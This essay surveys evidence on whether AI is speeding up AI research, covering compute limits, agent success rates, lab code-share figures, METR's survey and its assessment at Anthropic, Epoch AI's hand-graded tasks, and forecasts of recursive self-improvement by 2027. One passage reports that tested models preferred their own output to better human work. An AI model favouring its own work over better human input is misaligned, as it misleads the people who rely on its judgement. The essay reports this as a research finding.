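Companies can save computing by testing ideas on small models and extrapolating to large ones. If a model a thousandth of the size gives a reliable answer, a company can run 1,000 experiments with the computing needed for one full-size experiment. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales. But if the frontier model becomes ten times larger and the small model must stay at a thousandth of its size, each experiment becomes ten times larger too. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed ability to extrapolate therefore gives a one-time gain and doesn't change whether progress can keep accelerating.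 To change that, AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolation. Small tests would also miss algorithms that help only in large training runs.

More efficient algorithms alone don't solve the problem, because they improve the small experiments and the frontier run by the same proportion. Chan and colleagues suggest other ways around it, such as using approaches that need less computing or repeatedly improving a finished model instead of waiting three months or more for a new training run.

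Researchers can also choose their experiments better. Choi and colleagues built a system that groups research ideas, ranks them by promise, tests the best ones and updates the ranking. On ten programming and model-building tasks, it reached the strongest rival system's best score up to 3.1 times faster. Its final scores were only 1.6 to 4.9 percentage points higher on average. The tasks were scored automatically, so the result is weaker evidence about ideas that only a large training run can test.

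An episode at OpenAI suggests that a shortage of chips still limits experiments. In August the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the following week the computing used for training experiments on models of that class fell by 59 percent. Experiments on other models took up about 85 percent of the freed capacity. If computing had been plentiful, much more of that capacity would probably have stood idle.

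### What OpenAI, Google and Anthropic count

By mid-August, according to OpenAI's September report, its research organization used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at public prices. By the company's November report, the median had risen to $2,400 a day, or about $600,000 over a working year. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the heaviest use at $23,000 a day. These figures don't show how much AI contributes to the research, since an agent can work all day on a failed attempt.

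Success rates are more informative. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, November 2026), which has the same main title as the September report, estimates that agents completed without help 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run models for users.

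Suppose every task would take a person three hours, describing it to an agent and checking the result takes half an hour, and a failed attempt saves nothing. An agent with a 46 percent success rate would then reduce the person's average time per task to about 2.1 hours, a saving of 29 percent.

| Kind of task | Success rate | Human time per task | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | 1.1 hours | 2.7 times |
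| All two-to-four-hour tasks | 46% | 2.1 hours | 1.4 times |
| Code for serving models | 25% | 2.75 hours | 1.1 times |

A project with one task from each row would take six hours of human time instead of nine, and almost half of those six would go to the code for serving models. The success rate also depends on which tasks researchers hand over, so it could stay flat while agents become much more useful if researchers give better agents harder tasks. For its September figures, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks with an unclear outcome. Over the preceding six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

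Google DeepMind has reported the least acceleration. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that in October the company found no significant speedup in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The company credited the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing and organizational investment.

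A month later, The News International (2026) reported a different view from an interview with Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, who called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Newer models may explain the difference, or AI's help may have offset a slowdown elsewhere, leaving the overall rate steady. The October finding deserves more weight because it rests on a measurement, while the interview included no comparable figure.

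Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the making of a model into engineering, which includes writing code, and research, so this figure mostly measures engineering. Chan and colleagues also cite a figure closer to research: the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

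Lines of code can mislead even as a measure of engineering. In a July note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa suggests that AI code may be more than twice as long as human code that does the same job. He adds that AI may be speeding up low-stakes code that nobody would have written before, worth only 5 to 20 percent as much as ordinary code. Suppose a researcher used to write 1,000 lines a week and now produces 4,000. If AI needs two lines where a person needs one, the new code does the work of 2,000 old lines. If half of it is worth a tenth as much as ordinary code, the week's output is worth 1,100 old lines, a gain of 10 percent.

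### Asking the researchers

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers and 87 software engineers. It asked them separately how much AI increased their speed and how much it increased the value of their work. The two can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in an hour instead of a week, but this adds little value if the project hardly needed the chart.

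The median respondent reported working three times as fast but creating only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. On one version of the question, the median estimate for value was 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and the median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5 times.

Even the lower figures may be too high. In an early 2025 experiment, METR found that people overestimated AI's effect on their working time by an average of 40 percentage points. METR's own staff, who knew about that result, gave the lowest answers of any group in the survey. Only about 2 percent of the people METR contacted by email replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. METR also examined seven respondents who claimed gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. It could inspect public work by only two of them, and both had overstated their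 gains.

Experiments, by contrast, can understate the speedup. METR (2026) tried to repeat its study of software developers, but some developers held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, so the measured gain is probably a lower bound. The true speedup likely lies between the survey and experimental estimates, which are far apart.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

A company whose researchers become twice as productive doesn't necessarily make progress twice as fast, because they still have to wait for experiments. People disagree about how much more productive researchers would have to become to double the pace of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes Anthropic's estimate that it would take roughly ten times the gain the company observed, which suggests researchers would have to be about 40 times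 as productive. The post itself estimates that 5 times would be enough, and Kwa guesses about 3.5.

These numbers differ less than they seem to. Under Amdahl's law, each one corresponds to a different share of research time that depends on researchers rather than computing. The table's last two columns show how much faster progress would be if researchers became 2 or 4 times as productive.

| Estimate | Productivity gain needed to double progress | Share that depends on researchers | Progress if the gain is 2 times | Progress if the gain is 4 times |
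|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 times | 51% | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| Redwood Research | 5 times | 63% | 1.5 times | 1.9 times |
| Kwa | 3.5 times | 70% | 1.5 times | 2.1 times |

At the productivity gains people report today, all three estimates imply that AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.3 to 2.1. The estimates would diverge only if researchers became far more productive. In that case, the speedup would be limited to a factor of about 2 under the first estimate and 3.3 under the last. The three sources define productivity slightly differently, so the shares are approximate.

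### The pace at Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from outsiders who examined a company's internal data. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They concluded that the company's models were probably improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other companies gave 1.4.

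METR is confident that faster growth in training computing did not cause the acceleration, which means that software had to produce the whole increase. If software and computing each contributed half of the earlier progress, and computing kept contributing at its old pace, software progress must have become three times as fast to double the overall pace. If overall progress became only 1.4 times as fast, which is the lower estimate, software progress became 1.8 times as fast. That fits the survey-based figures better.

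METR guesses that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though that share is less certain than the acceleration itself. Epoch AI found that growth in the best scores on its index had already sped up by 90 percent in April 2024, around the time companies began to build reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. AI was doing far less of the research then, so a new training method can also nearly double the pace. METR thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the speedup in late 2025 as well.

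Outsiders can't check the most important evidence. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, saying it could help competitors. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public risk report in August acknowledged a significant speedup from AI but put it below a doubling. But the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, and the company considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

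*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) emphasizes another of METR's findings, that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is evidence against an immediate shortage of chips, but staff and computing power were growing throughout the period, so it doesn't show that the acceleration could sustain itself. METR also found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

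### Real tasks at Epoch AI

Most of this evidence is about well-specified tasks, where somebody has already decided what to do and how to recognize success. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published in November, Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. No model met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores.

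The weaknesses were mostly in judgment. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, a serious flaw in a system that has to choose which of many ideas to test with an expensive experiment. They did better at a more defined task, analyzing a data center, where two Claude models reached the level of a paid contractor.

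Epoch AI studies trends in AI and doesn't train frontier models, so its tasks are an imperfect guide to research at a company like Anthropic. Its results are nevertheless consistent with OpenAI's. In the September report, high-level planning made up a tiny fraction of the text agents produced, and people still set priorities and judged which results to pursue.

### Forecasts and the inputs they treat as scarce

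On 10 November, five days after METR's assessment, the AI Futures Project (2026), the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, shortened its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All the forecasters now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Before the update, the forecaster who expected it soonest gave it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. They now give AI a 35 to 65 percent chance of beating top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

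Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, draws a similar conclusion from METR's report. He considers the acceleration several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, and says a naive extrapolation puts us less than a year from full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors.

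On the same day as the new forecasts, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) published *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They also expect AI to improve quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but they don't assume it leads to superintelligence. They argue that how fast people and organizations change will determine how fast AI affects the world. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

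The early forecast makes most sense if skilled labor is the scarce input in AI research. AI that can do that labor would remove the main limit, and existing chips would be enough to keep progress accelerating. Kapoor and colleagues think the scarce inputs are judgment on open-ended work and institutions' ability to adapt. Neither forecast depends mainly on a shortage of chips, but Whitfill and Wu's second estimate would be strong evidence against the early forecast if better data confirmed it.

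The forecasts are partly about different events. AI could replace the best AI researchers in 2027 while hospitals, courts and factories took decades to change. The forecasts conflict more directly over whether success at long, well-specified tasks will carry over to open-ended research. Anthropic cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, could handle tasks that take people at least 16 hours. Three months of full-time work is about 500 hours, and reaching that length would take about five more doublings. That would take 15 months at the recent pace of one doubling every three months, which Chan and colleagues use, or about 22 months at the slower pace of one every 131 days.

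Such an extrapolation is an estimate of when AI might complete a three-month project that somebody has specified and can grade, not of when AI will know which project to start. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but it describes that system as working under human supervision, so people would still make at least some of the decisions about which projects to start.
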